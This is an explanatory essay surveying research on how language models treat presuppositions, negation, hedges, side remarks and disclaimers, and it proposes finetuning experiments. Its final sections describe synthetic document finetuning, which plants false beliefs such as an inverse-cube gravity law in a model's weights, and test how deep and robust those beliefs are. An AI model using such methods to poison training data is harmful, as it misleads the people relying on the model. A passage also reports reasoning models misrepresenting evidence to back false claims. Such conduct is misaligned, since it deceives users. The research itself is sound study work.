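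In ordinary prose, a trigger is often a good cue that its presupposition holds, even under negation. Except with clause-embedding verbs, negation removed the inference in only 2 to 21% of the NOPE sentences, depending on the trigger. A model could easily learn this regularity by predicting text, since writers who mention "Bill's handyman", even to deny that he won, tend to go on as if the handyman exists. Jeretič and colleagues found some support for this explanation when three experts examined 200 MultiNLI pairs. At least two of the experts agreed on only eight examples of presupposition, and just one of those was a kind that IMPPRES tests. BERT must therefore have learned most of what it knew about triggers from ordinary text, before its NLI training.

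A cue of this kind would fall between the mention and commitment predictions. A model that relied on it would respond to the meaning of "stopped", not just to "Odile Brask" appearing near "bees", but it wouldn't take into account whether the rest of the sentence cancels the presupposition. Suppose we train copies of a model on each of these sentences and then ask, "Did Odile Brask keep bees in the past?"

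| Training text | Mention | Trigger as cue | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile Brask hasn't stopped keeping bees. | yes | yes | yes |
| Odile Brask hasn't started keeping bees. | yes | no | no |
| If Odile Brask ever kept bees, she has stopped keeping them. | yes | yes | as before |

Comparing "stopped" with "started" would rule out simple association, but only a sentence like the last one could show that the model had stored what the writer was committed to being true. None of these studies trained a model on such sentences and then asked about them without showing it the text. They also don't show whether a model would accept a false presupposition in a user's question, which *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests separately.

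If models learn by tracking projection, negated text is a fairly safe source of background facts. They would learn that Odile used to keep bees from a sentence that takes it for granted, but not from one where the writer withdraws it. If they learn from the trigger alone, they would still learn the right background from most negated text, but they would go wrong on text meant to reject a presupposition. In the correction "Odile Brask hasn't stopped keeping bees, because she never kept any", the word "stopped" would then strengthen the belief that the writer meant to correct, while the second clause would weaken it.

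## Clauses under "knows", "thinks" and "might"

A reader must infer from "stopped" that Odile Brask used to keep bees. Much hedged text instead states the claim in full inside another clause, after words such as "the council did not know that", "some believe that" or "it might be that". The claim can be worded the same way each time, so only the words before it show whether the writer vouches for it.

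| Training sentence | What the writer is committed to |
|---|---|
| The council did not know that Odile Brask kept bees. | She kept bees. |
| The council did not think that Odile Brask kept bees. | Nothing about the bees, only about the council's opinion. |
| I don't think that Odile Brask kept bees. | She probably didn't. |
| Some believe that Odile Brask kept bees. | Nothing about the bees. |
| The council said that Odile Brask kept bees. | Nothing about the bees, on Karttunen's account. |
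| It might be that Odile Brask kept bees. | Possibly she did. |

The mention prediction is "yes" for all six sentences. The second and third differ because of *neg-raising*, in which people understand "don't think that she did" as "think that she didn't". The belief that she didn't is the council's when the subject is "the council" and the writer's when it is "I".

Some verbs followed by "to" allow a sharper test. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, describe these verbs by their *signatures*, a notation that builds on Karttunen's work. The first symbol in a signature shows whether the embedded event happened if the sentence is positive, and the second shows whether it happened if the sentence is negated. "Manage to" is +/− and "forget to" is −/+. So "Odile Brask didn't manage to register her bees" means the bees are unregistered, while "Odile Brask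 didn't forget to register her bees" means they are registered. A model that stores commitments should give opposite answers after training on these two sentences, whereas "know" and "think" only contrast a definite answer with no answer.

### Commitment in real text

Invented sentences like these have no context. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) studies how readers interpret such clauses in real text, using 1,200 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and recorded American dialogue. Each passage has up to two sentences or turns of context, followed by a sentence in which a verb such as "know", "think" or "tell" takes a clause and is itself under one of the four entailment-cancelling operators. For each passage, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is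 true).

The negative half of the scale turned out to be useful. In one dialogue, a dog lover uses "know" like "think", saying they don't know that they would ever want a cat. All eight raters took them to be at least fairly sure that they wouldn't.

Ratings for the same verb varied widely. "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" got +3 from everyone, while "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. "Tell", which linguists don't usually count as factive, ranged from −0.75 to +3.

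De Marneffe and colleagues then measured how much of the variation each feature explained, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Whether the verb was factive scored 0.126, whether its subject was "I", "you" or someone else scored 0.124, and the identity of the individual verb scored 0.228. In about two thirds of the passages, raters disagreed about whether the speaker was committed to the clause. These passages provide no agreed answer to compare a model with, so a finetuning experiment should start from the sentences on which raters agree.

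### When the verb points the wrong way

Jiang and de Marneffe used the CommitmentBank and six other datasets to test BERT on *event factuality*, the task of predicting how far an author presents an event as having happened. Three of the seven datasets concern embedded clauses, three contain news and one contains web text. BERT outputs a number on the same scale from −3 to +3. In *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* (2019), they had found that older systems did well on negated passages from the CommitmentBank but poorly on conditionals.

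After finetuning, BERT's predictions correlated with the correct ratings at 0.86 or better on six of the seven datasets, and at 0.57 on the other, a news dataset. But when BERT learned only from the news and web datasets, its correlation on the CommitmentBank was 0.59. Its high scores depended on having seen rated examples of the same verbs in the same constructions.

To see what BERT had learned from those examples, the researchers calculated an expected rating for each test sentence, mostly by averaging the ratings of training sentences with the same verb and construction. The further the true rating was from the expected one, the larger BERT's error tended to be. Most sentences with "I was convinced that" have ratings between 0 and 1.5, and BERT predicted about 1 for all of them. One narrator says they were convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, then adds, "but it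 appears I was mistaken". Readers rated the clause about people turning up −2, but BERT predicted 0.98.

BERT had also learned that "I don't think" usually makes the following clause false, and it applied this too broadly. In one example, a writer says "I do not believe I am being unduly boastful" in claiming that very few items ever needed amendment. Readers accepted the claim, with a rating of 2.3, but BERT predicted a rating of −1.94.

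Two annotators examined the worst tenth of the predictions. They traced 61.8% of the 55 errors on the CommitmentBank to context that BERT had failed to use. The figure was only 11.6% on a dataset of short, isolated sentences, which had little context to miss. Most training documents are more like the CommitmentBank, because their sentences come with context.

The results for "say" complicate the commitment prediction. The linguists who labelled one of the news datasets marked events under "say" as neutral, because people can report false things. Untrained readers often treat such events as facts. BERT did too, and this accounted for 44% of its errors on that dataset. A model that learns what "the council said" as fact may therefore be reading as most people do, even though Karttunen's account doesn't support that inference.

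### Second-hand claims and newer models

Larger models do discount second-hand claims, but not by much. In Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*, models estimated the probability of a statement before and after receiving one new piece of information. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The new information was presented either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". Across 15 model configurations, the new information moved the estimates in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The second-hand wording clearly reduced this movement in 13 of the 15, by 2 to 9 points.

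In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) put 3,462 false claims, such as London being the capital of France, into 19 forms each, then asked models whether the claim was true and whether the real fact was true. Averaged over 16 models, "might" and reports of someone's belief ("My brother believes...") were significantly less persuasive than a random ordering of the forms would predict, and appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive. Hearsay ("I've heard that..."), presuppositions and appositives were in neither group.

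"Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive forms. This may not be an error, since someone asked to suppose this and then name the capital may reasonably answer within the supposition. The test can't distinguish such an answer from actual belief, but a question asked after training, without the sentence in view, largely could.

"Some believe that Odile keeps bees" makes one claim about people's beliefs and contains another about bees, and models often confuse the two. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked, "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, but accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when X was true. With "I vaguely remember that X" the gap was 50 points, while with "I seriously doubt that X"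 accuracy was 14 points higher when X was false. In many cases, the models' written reasoning checked whether X was true. Telling the models not to check this raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

"Thinks" may even be slight evidence against the claim it introduces. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that both people and language models lean towards attributing a false belief to a character when the text says "thinks", perhaps because the writer could have chosen "knows". If models learn this too, training on "some think that Odile keeps bees" could make them a little less likely to say that she does.

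### From "might" to "probably"

A model that stores "might" correctly also has to draw the right inferences from it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, published in July 2026, tests this with 14,320 generated prompts covering 13 inference patterns. Ten of the patterns are valid, such as inferring "might" from "probably", and three are invalid, such as inferring "probably" from "might" or "certain" from "probably". Each prompt gives one or more premises and asks either a plain yes/no question ("Is it true that...?") or a negated one ("Is it false that...?"). The 29 models answered with reasoning switched off or at a minimum wherever possible.

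Overall accuracy ranged from 20.2% to 81.8%. Since a model can score about half by always saying "yes", the researchers also calculated a *competence floor*, the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no". Only nine models had a floor above 50%. The four kinds of question give a more favourable picture of the stronger models (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Valid, plain | Invalid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated |
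|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 76.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 76.2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 16.0 | 87.8 |

Qwen3 0.6B answers "yes" to nearly everything. Gemma 4 31B and Opus do well on plain questions and fail mainly in the last column, where the benchmark's answer is sometimes debatable. For example, if Odile might be at a party, is it false that she will probably be there? The benchmark's answer is "yes", but "might" leaves open whether she probably will be, so a careful reader would say one can't tell.

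Accuracy on the benchmark also depended on how the negation was written. It was 52.3% on questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when "not correct" or "not valid" replaced the adjective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, because its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. But "Is it not correct that...?" invites agreement in ordinary English, as the researchers acknowledge. The negation is also in the question rather than in the hedged statement, so the gap doesn't show that models treat "unlikely" and "not likely" differently when they read them in a text.

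### Hedges lost before training

All of this assumes that the hedge is still in the text when the model reads it, which may not be true if another model has summarised or paraphrased the text first. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then used a sixth model, checked against human ratings, to judge whether the expressed certainty had changed. It changed in 30 to 49% of rewrites on average, depending on the model, and in up to 75% when the task was to rewrite a finding as newspaper copy. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often in the medical text. When the instructions included preserving the original certainty, increases and decreases were roughly equally common, but certainty still changed in about 40% of rewrites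 of the scientific findings.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) found the same problem in products that give AI agents a long-term memory. Two of them, mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to extract "facts" from conversations. Kwon gave each product five versions of a casual, second-hand remark about a person's access rights, and both recorded a confident statement every time. A control system that stored the conversation word for word did not. A third product, Zep, turned none of 12 claims with "probably" into flat facts, but did so with 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone.

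Kwon also tested how five models acted on hedged notes placed directly in their prompts. When a note stated a false access level without a hedge, the models wrongly approved 81% of requests. Average approvals fell to between 0 and 13%, depending on the model, when the note used "probably", "may" or "might", but only to between 27 and 54% when it used hearsay. Four of the five models acted on "reportedly" exactly as they did on an unhedged statement. Models therefore discount hearsay hedges least, and memory systems drop these hedges most readily.

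The hedge disappears when a model rewrites the remark, not when the system converts text into the vectors it uses for search. Kwon trained a linear probe on vectors of hedged and unhedged notes, and the probe told them apart perfectly, even for people who weren't in its training data. That helps only if the system stores the original wording, since a rewritten note has no hedge to encode. Telling the extracting model to keep the speaker's degree of certainty cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10%.

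Kwon's experiments use stored notes that a model reads in context, and they don't change its weights. But they suggest how hedged claims could reach the weights as facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of Belem's radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A model trained on such paraphrases might learn many of the claims as facts even if it correctly tracked which claims its training text presented as true. Concluding that a model ignores hedges therefore requires checking that the hedges were still in its training text.

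The sources used here do not settle whether a model keeps a hedge that does reach it in training, because none of them finetunes a model on the same claim under different hedges. The wordings from Du and colleagues would be a good starting point for such an experiment, with invented claims in place of false ones about familiar places. A model trained on "Odile Brask might keep bees" could answer "yes" when asked whether she does, even if it learned this only as a possibility. The experiment should therefore compare the model's probability of "yes" with that of a copy trained on the plain assertion. For "some believe", it should also ask whether anyone believes the claim.

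## Side remarks and false assumptions

Someone who answers "no" to "Odile Brask, who keeps bees, owns a car" denies only that she owns a car. To object to a side remark or a presupposition, people usually have to say something like "hey, wait a minute". So readers may scrutinize a false claim less when a writer puts it in a side remark or takes it for granted than when the writer asserts it.

Some human evidence supports this for presuppositions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites experiments by Thoma and colleagues in which presuppositions persuaded people more than assertions did, if people accommodated them. It also cites evidence that people process presupposed content faster and less thoroughly.

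For a language model, "less scrutiny" could mean replying to the main point without addressing the side remark, answering a question without correcting a false assumption in it, or absorbing the false claim more readily from training text. The experiments below measure the first two, but only the third concerns what a model learns from training.

### Which clause gets the reply

Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *No, they did not*, generated 300 sentences such as "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog." The two clauses in each sentence call for different auxiliary verbs, so a short reply shows which clause it denies. "No, he did not" denies that the nurse adopted the dog, while "No, he does not" denies the interest in French cuisine. In an earlier experiment by Syrett and Koev, people choosing between two plain denials picked the one aimed at the main clause 73.9%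 of the time. BERT and RoBERTa favored the main-clause denial almost every time. Some smaller models mostly favored "did" and "does", regardless of which clause those words matched.

A model might never produce the replies that a researcher writes for it, so Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, reused the 300 sentences but had the models write their own replies. For "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" the method has four steps:

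1. Divide the sentence into "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. Have the model generate replies to each half separately, and keep the ten most probable replies to each.
3. Put the original sentence back together.
4. Pair every reply about fame with every reply about pasta, and count how often the reply about fame is the more probable response to the whole sentence.

With $U$ for the whole sentence and $n = 10$ replies of each kind, the model's preference for the main clause is

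$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[s(r_i^{\text{main}} \mid U) > s(r_j^{\text{side}} \mid U)\bigr], \qquad s(r \mid U) = \frac{\log p(r \mid U)}{|r|}.$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|r|$ keeps long replies from losing just because they are long. If the reply about fame wins 70 of the 100 comparisons, the score is 0.7. A score of 0.5 means no preference.

The main clause comes last in these sentences, so a model that simply favours the most recent text would also score above 0.5. As a control, Kim and Misra ran the same procedure on "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both halves belong to the main point. Recency should affect both constructions equally, so only a model that distinguishes side remarks from the main point should score higher on the original sentences than on the control.

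The experiment covered ten models: Llama 3 8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 500 million to 7 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The preference for the last clause was stronger when the other clause was a side remark. In a regression, the coefficient for the construction was 0.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, with another 0.11 for its interaction with instruction tuning. So instruction tuning strengthened the effect, though nobody designed it to. Neither model size nor swapping the facts between the clauses made a notable difference.

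A second experiment started the replies with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" "Hey, wait a minute!" weakened the models' preference for the main clause, but only in sentences with a side remark, and the models still favoured the main clause overall. People react more strongly to this phrase. When Syrett and Koev's participants had to object to a side remark, 77% chose "Hey, wait a minute" over "That's not true". Instruction tuning didn't bring the models closer to human responses.

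These results are decent evidence that models distinguish the main point from a side remark when they reply. They are little evidence that models accept the side remark, because a model that ignored it altogether would score just as high. Kim and Misra also tested side remarks only in the middle of a sentence. Linguists have argued that a side remark at the end of a sentence behaves more like part of the main point, so the models' preference for replying to the main point might shrink there.

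### Questions with a false assumption

Sieker and colleagues tested whether models would reject plainly false assumptions. Their German prompts placed well-known politicians at the conferences of rival parties. For example, they asked whether the audience didn't applaud after Lars Klingbeil, of the centre-left SPD, gave a speech at the conference of the centre-right CDU. They made 1,104 prompts by combining 23 triggers with three forms of question (plain, negated, and with a word like "possibly"), likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties. Each model answered every prompt three times, and human annotators classified the answers.

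| Model | Rejected the assumption (%) | Unclear (%) | Went along with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6 | 34.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 91.5 |

GPT-4o's responses depended heavily on how plausible the assumptions were. It accepted 18% of those about likely activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also rejected 91% of the assumptions when the parties were the Left and the AfD, which are far apart, and 70% when they were the Left and the SPD, which are closer. Human readers also accept plausible presuppositions more easily, although the study didn't test people.

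GPT-4o's rejection rate stayed between 83 and 85% whether the question was plain, negated or contained "possibly". The rate should be stable, because the assumption projects from all three forms and is equally false in each. Llama's rate was 21% for plain questions, 16% for negated ones and 9% for those with "possibly".

Two gaps in the design limit what we can conclude. None of the prompts asserted the false claim outright, so the results can't show that presupposing it made the models less likely to object. The assumptions were also all false, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

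### The cost of objecting more often

Newer models do object to false assumptions more often. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best model fully corrected 27.2% of the false assumptions in 585 questions written as if by cancer patients and their families, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. Those questions were unusually hard, because Zhu and colleagues built the set from ones that a leading model had already failed on. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false assumptions 80.0% of the time on a different test, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

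Models still vary widely in how often they object to nonsensical questions. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, on a benchmark of such questions, models from every vendor accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025. Arena later listed clear objection rates from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations.

But a model can also reject many false assumptions because it doubts true ones too. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave models individual assumptions taken from questions and asked whether each was true. Without any reference material, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 93% of the false assumptions in the cancer questions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With web search, on simpler questions built from a database of facts, it recognized 94% of the false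 assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

This matters because most real questions don't contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues checked 100 questions that users had put to a chatbot and judged that only about 13% of them did. They therefore weighted each method's scores accordingly, with $V_F$ for questions with a false assumption and $V_T$ for the rest:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

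Under this weighting, a method that gains a full point on questions with false assumptions still lowers the overall score if it loses more than 0.15 points on the others. The model got the best overall score when it answered without any special method for catching false assumptions.

### Going along without believing

A model may also accept an assumption that it would reject if asked directly. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, recombined parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", and kept only those that never appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens. In some questions, they asked whether the thing exists. In others, they assumed it does and asked what it means, when it began or where it took place. The table shows how often, in percent, models answered as if the thing were real.

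| Model | Kind of name | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | terms | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | events, works and places | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

When asked directly, GPT-OSS almost never said that an invented term existed, yet it told users where most of these terms came from. It would be odd to say that it believed in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same split when asked what terms meant, but for events, works and places it was about as likely to go wrong whether the question asked if the thing existed or assumed that it did. Llama did better when asked about dates and places than when asked directly whether something existed. Presupposing that a thing exists often makes models go along with it, but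 the effect depends on the model and on what the question asks.

Models' written reasoning sometimes shows the same split. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* tested models in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims, each worded at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. With reasoning on, the models failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37 to 70% at the strongest level. The researchers read 240 of these failures, from GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the claim, and in 43% it selected or misrepresented evidence to make the claim look better. The two strongest levels ask for text that supports the claim, so in some of these failures the model was probably just following the request.

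### From the prompt to the weights

A model's weights don't change when it lets a false assumption pass in conversation. To conclude that it would also absorb the assumption during training, we would need some reason to think that whatever stops it from objecting also affects how training changes it.

People seem to check presuppositions less because they attend to them less. This explanation doesn't carry over to language model training, because the training loss has no step at which a model accepts or rejects a claim, and it counts the tokens of a side remark the same as any others. Whether a model objects to a false assumption in conversation also depends heavily on how its developers trained it to treat users. A model trained to be polite might let a falsehood pass in conversation yet not absorb it from training text, while one trained to challenge users might object to a falsehood that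 it would absorb.

Real training text could still make models more likely to learn false claims from side remarks than from assertions. If writers mostly respond to one another's main points, as models do, they will often rebut a false assertion nearby but leave a false side remark uncorrected, so a model trained on both would see more evidence against the assertion. This explanation is a guess about what the text contains, and it doesn't assume that the model reads side remarks less critically.

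The sources used here do not settle whether models absorb presupposed or parenthetical claims more readily than asserted ones. A finetuning experiment could test this by presenting the same false claim, such as that Reykjavik has a metro, as a presupposition, a parenthetical remark and an assertion, with and without a negation in the main clause.

| Position of the claim | Affirmative sentence | Negated sentence |
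|---|---|---|
| Main clause | Reykjavik has a metro. | Reykjavik doesn't have a metro. |
| Presupposition | Reykjavik's metro runs at night. | Reykjavik's metro doesn't run at night. |
| Side remark | Reykjavik, which has a metro, is expensive. | Reykjavik, which has a metro, isn't expensive. |

One would train a separate copy of the model on each of the six versions, with the same number of documents and mentions of the metro, and then ask each copy whether Reykjavik has one. If $p$ is the probability of "yes", absorption is the change in its log odds:

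$$A = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1 - p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 20% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 92%, which makes it possible to compare claims that start at different percentages.

Under the commitment prediction, all three affirmative sentences raise $A$, and negation reverses or removes the effect only in the main clause. Under the mention prediction, all six versions raise $A$ by similar amounts. If the model learns only what texts of this type contain, $A$ stays near zero for all six.

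If presuppositions and side remarks receive less scrutiny than plain assertions, they should have a larger $A$ in the affirmative column. This advantage should also depend on the model having something to check the claim against, so the experiment needs a second set of sentences about an invented person, such as Odile Brask and her bees. If the advantage appears for Reykjavik but not for Odile, reduced scrutiny is a plausible explanation. If it appears for both, something about the wording is more likely responsible.

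To rule out mere association, the presupposition and the side remark each need a matched sentence that mentions a metro but commits the writer to the claim that the city doesn't have one. Suitable sentences would be "Reykjavik's lack of a metro doesn't bother visitors" for the presupposition and "Reykjavik, which doesn't have a metro, isn't expensive" for the side remark.

The PhantomBench results suggest that a model asked how many lines the Reykjavik metro has might invent a number even without any training on the subject, so the test question has to be whether the metro exists. Also asking about something the texts never mention, such as a Reykjavik cable car, would show whether training had just made the model more likely to say "yes".

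Before training, one could also show the model each affirmative sentence in a prompt and record whether it objects. If the model later learns less from the sentences it objected to, how often it objects would help predict what it learns in training. If the two are unrelated, even a model that corrects every false assumption in conversation could still learn those assumptions from its training data.

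## Documents labelled false or fictional

A writer can deny a claim without changing the sentence that makes it. Fact-checkers often reprint a rumour word for word under a heading that calls it false, and novelists put a note at the front of the book. Here is a short invented document of this kind:

> Every statement below is false. Odile Brask keeps bees. Her hives stand behind the lifeboat station. She sells the honey at the harbour market.

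This could be an honest profile of Odile if the disclaimer in its first line were removed. The remaining sentences are all plain assertions, and a reader will discount them only by connecting them to the disclaimer.

A sensible reader who sees "every statement below is false" above a document takes the writer to be rejecting the whole story. "Her hives stand behind the lifeboat station" presupposes that Odile has hives. Under the theory of projection, an ordinary "not" applied to that sentence would preserve the presupposition, and the reader would conclude that the hives are somewhere else. The label instead resembles Karttunen's rarer sense of "not", which also removes presuppositions.

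The disclaimer on a document determines what a reader should conclude from it. Suppose a document says that Odile keeps bees. If it is labelled "false", the reader should conclude that she doesn't. If it is labelled "unreliable", the reader should go on believing whatever they believed before. If it is labelled "fictional", the reader may doubt that Odile exists. An experimenter who asks "Does Odile keep bees?" has to decide which answer counts as correct for each label, because "I don't know" is a good response after "unreliable" but an incomplete one after "false".

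### Two ways to fit the same text

Suppose we finetune a model on thousands of documents about Odile, all with the same disclaimer $d$ at the top. Leaving out the disclaimer's own tokens, the loss on one document is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid d, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the model initially gives "bees" a probability of 0.01 after "Odile Brask keeps", which adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, that contribution falls to about 0.1. At least two changes to the weights could produce this drop. The model could learn the claim outright, or it could learn to predict the claim only after a disclaimer.

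| Text before the blank | Probability of "bees", learned outright | Probability of "bees", learned only after a disclaimer | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement below is false. Odile Brask keeps ___ | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| Odile Brask keeps ___ | 0.9 | 0.01 | no |

The two solutions differ only in the second row, which never occurs in training, so they have the same loss. A model that had learned that Odile has no bees would also have that loss, since someone who knows the truth can still predict what a false document will contain. Low loss therefore doesn't show which of the three the model has learned.

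What the model learns must then depend on which solution training reaches first. In this example, the disclaimer doesn't improve prediction, because it appears above every document about Odile. Once the model has read her name, it can predict the word "bees" from a link between the name and bees, without using the disclaimer.

A disclaimer should better protect a model from learning a false claim if the model already gives that claim a low probability. Suppose a model gives "cube" a probability of 0.001 after "Gravity follows an inverse", but 0.05 if a warning about false statements comes first. The loss on that word is 6.9 without the warning and 3.0 with it. Because the warning already helps the model predict the false claim, training starts closer to a solution where the model predicts the claim only after a warning. This argument, if right, depends only on the loss and doesn't assume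 that the model judges whom to trust.

A disclaimer at the end of a document is weaker still. A left-to-right language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a later warning can't affect the prediction of "bees". With the disclaimer at the end, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}_{\text{the story}} \;\underbrace{-\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(d_j \mid x_{1:T}, d_{<j})}_{\text{the disclaimer}}.$$

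For any given weights, the first sum is the same as it would be without the disclaimer. The second sum can still change the weights, because it trains the model to expect a disclaimer after a story about Odile. With enough documents, the model might come to expect one from her name alone. But the loss doesn't require the model to use that expectation when someone just asks whether she keeps bees.

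### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

To see what models do in practice, we need a reliable way to make them absorb a claim in the first place. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used *synthetic document finetuning*, which builds on earlier work at Anthropic. The procedure has three steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false claim is true. One of their claims is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).
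2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short marker at the top of each document, mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, and finetune the target model on everything. The marker's own tokens don't count towards the loss.

Without the marker and the web pages, the finetuned models tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. The main experiments trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. They trained only *low-rank adapters*, which are small matrices added to a model's existing ones, and left the original weights unchanged.

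The researchers planted 24 false claims, in four groups of differing plausibility:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
| Recent events from before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
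| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

Models typically began to favour the planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims needed more text and more variety. For one of them, the rate of belief on open-ended questions was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when the researchers instead repeated 2,000 documents many times. The best predictor of success was the probability that the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training on the documents, which explained nearly 60% of the variation on most measures.

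Stating the claim clearly and consistently greatly helped the model learn it, but making the documents more realistic did not. It also did not matter whether the documents cited real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Before training on the documents, the Llama model rated most of them as obviously machine-written, but it still learned the claims in them.

### How deep the belief goes

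A model might repeat a planted claim when asked about it but not use it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured three parts of *belief depth*, which is how much a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. In one test, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Other tests asked the model to write software for a smart oven or asked it about safety rules in commercial kitchens.

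*Robustness* is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The third part is whether the model's internal representations of the claim resemble those of true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones, then applied the probes to the planted claims.

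Synthetic documents did well on all three. The planted claims influenced estimates several steps removed from them, the models mostly kept them through the debates, and the probes usually classified them as true. Llama also used false claims in practical tasks when they appeared only in its prompt, but it often gave those up under pressure. Longer reasoning did little to correct false claims. A version of Qwen3 32B that could reason at length before answering changed sides partway through in 10% or fewer of its answers, even when the researchers urged it to look for contradictions.

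Egregious claims were the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a stricter probing test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers looked for any single direction in the model's vectors that separated planted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. Some of the difference may come from the style of the synthetic documents, which use the word "surprising" unusually often, so the model doesn't necessarily treat a claim as false just because a probe can pick it out.

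"Belief" here is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour and internal vectors. It is a stricter standard than absorption, which concerns only the model's answers.

### The same documents with warnings attached

In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues describe putting disclaimers at the top of every document. The shortest described the document as "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. A third labelled the document a fake from "Makebelievistan".

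All three warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims. For more plausible claims, such as the one about Roman concrete, the researchers report "little to no impact", and the longest and most specific warning worked no better than the shortest.

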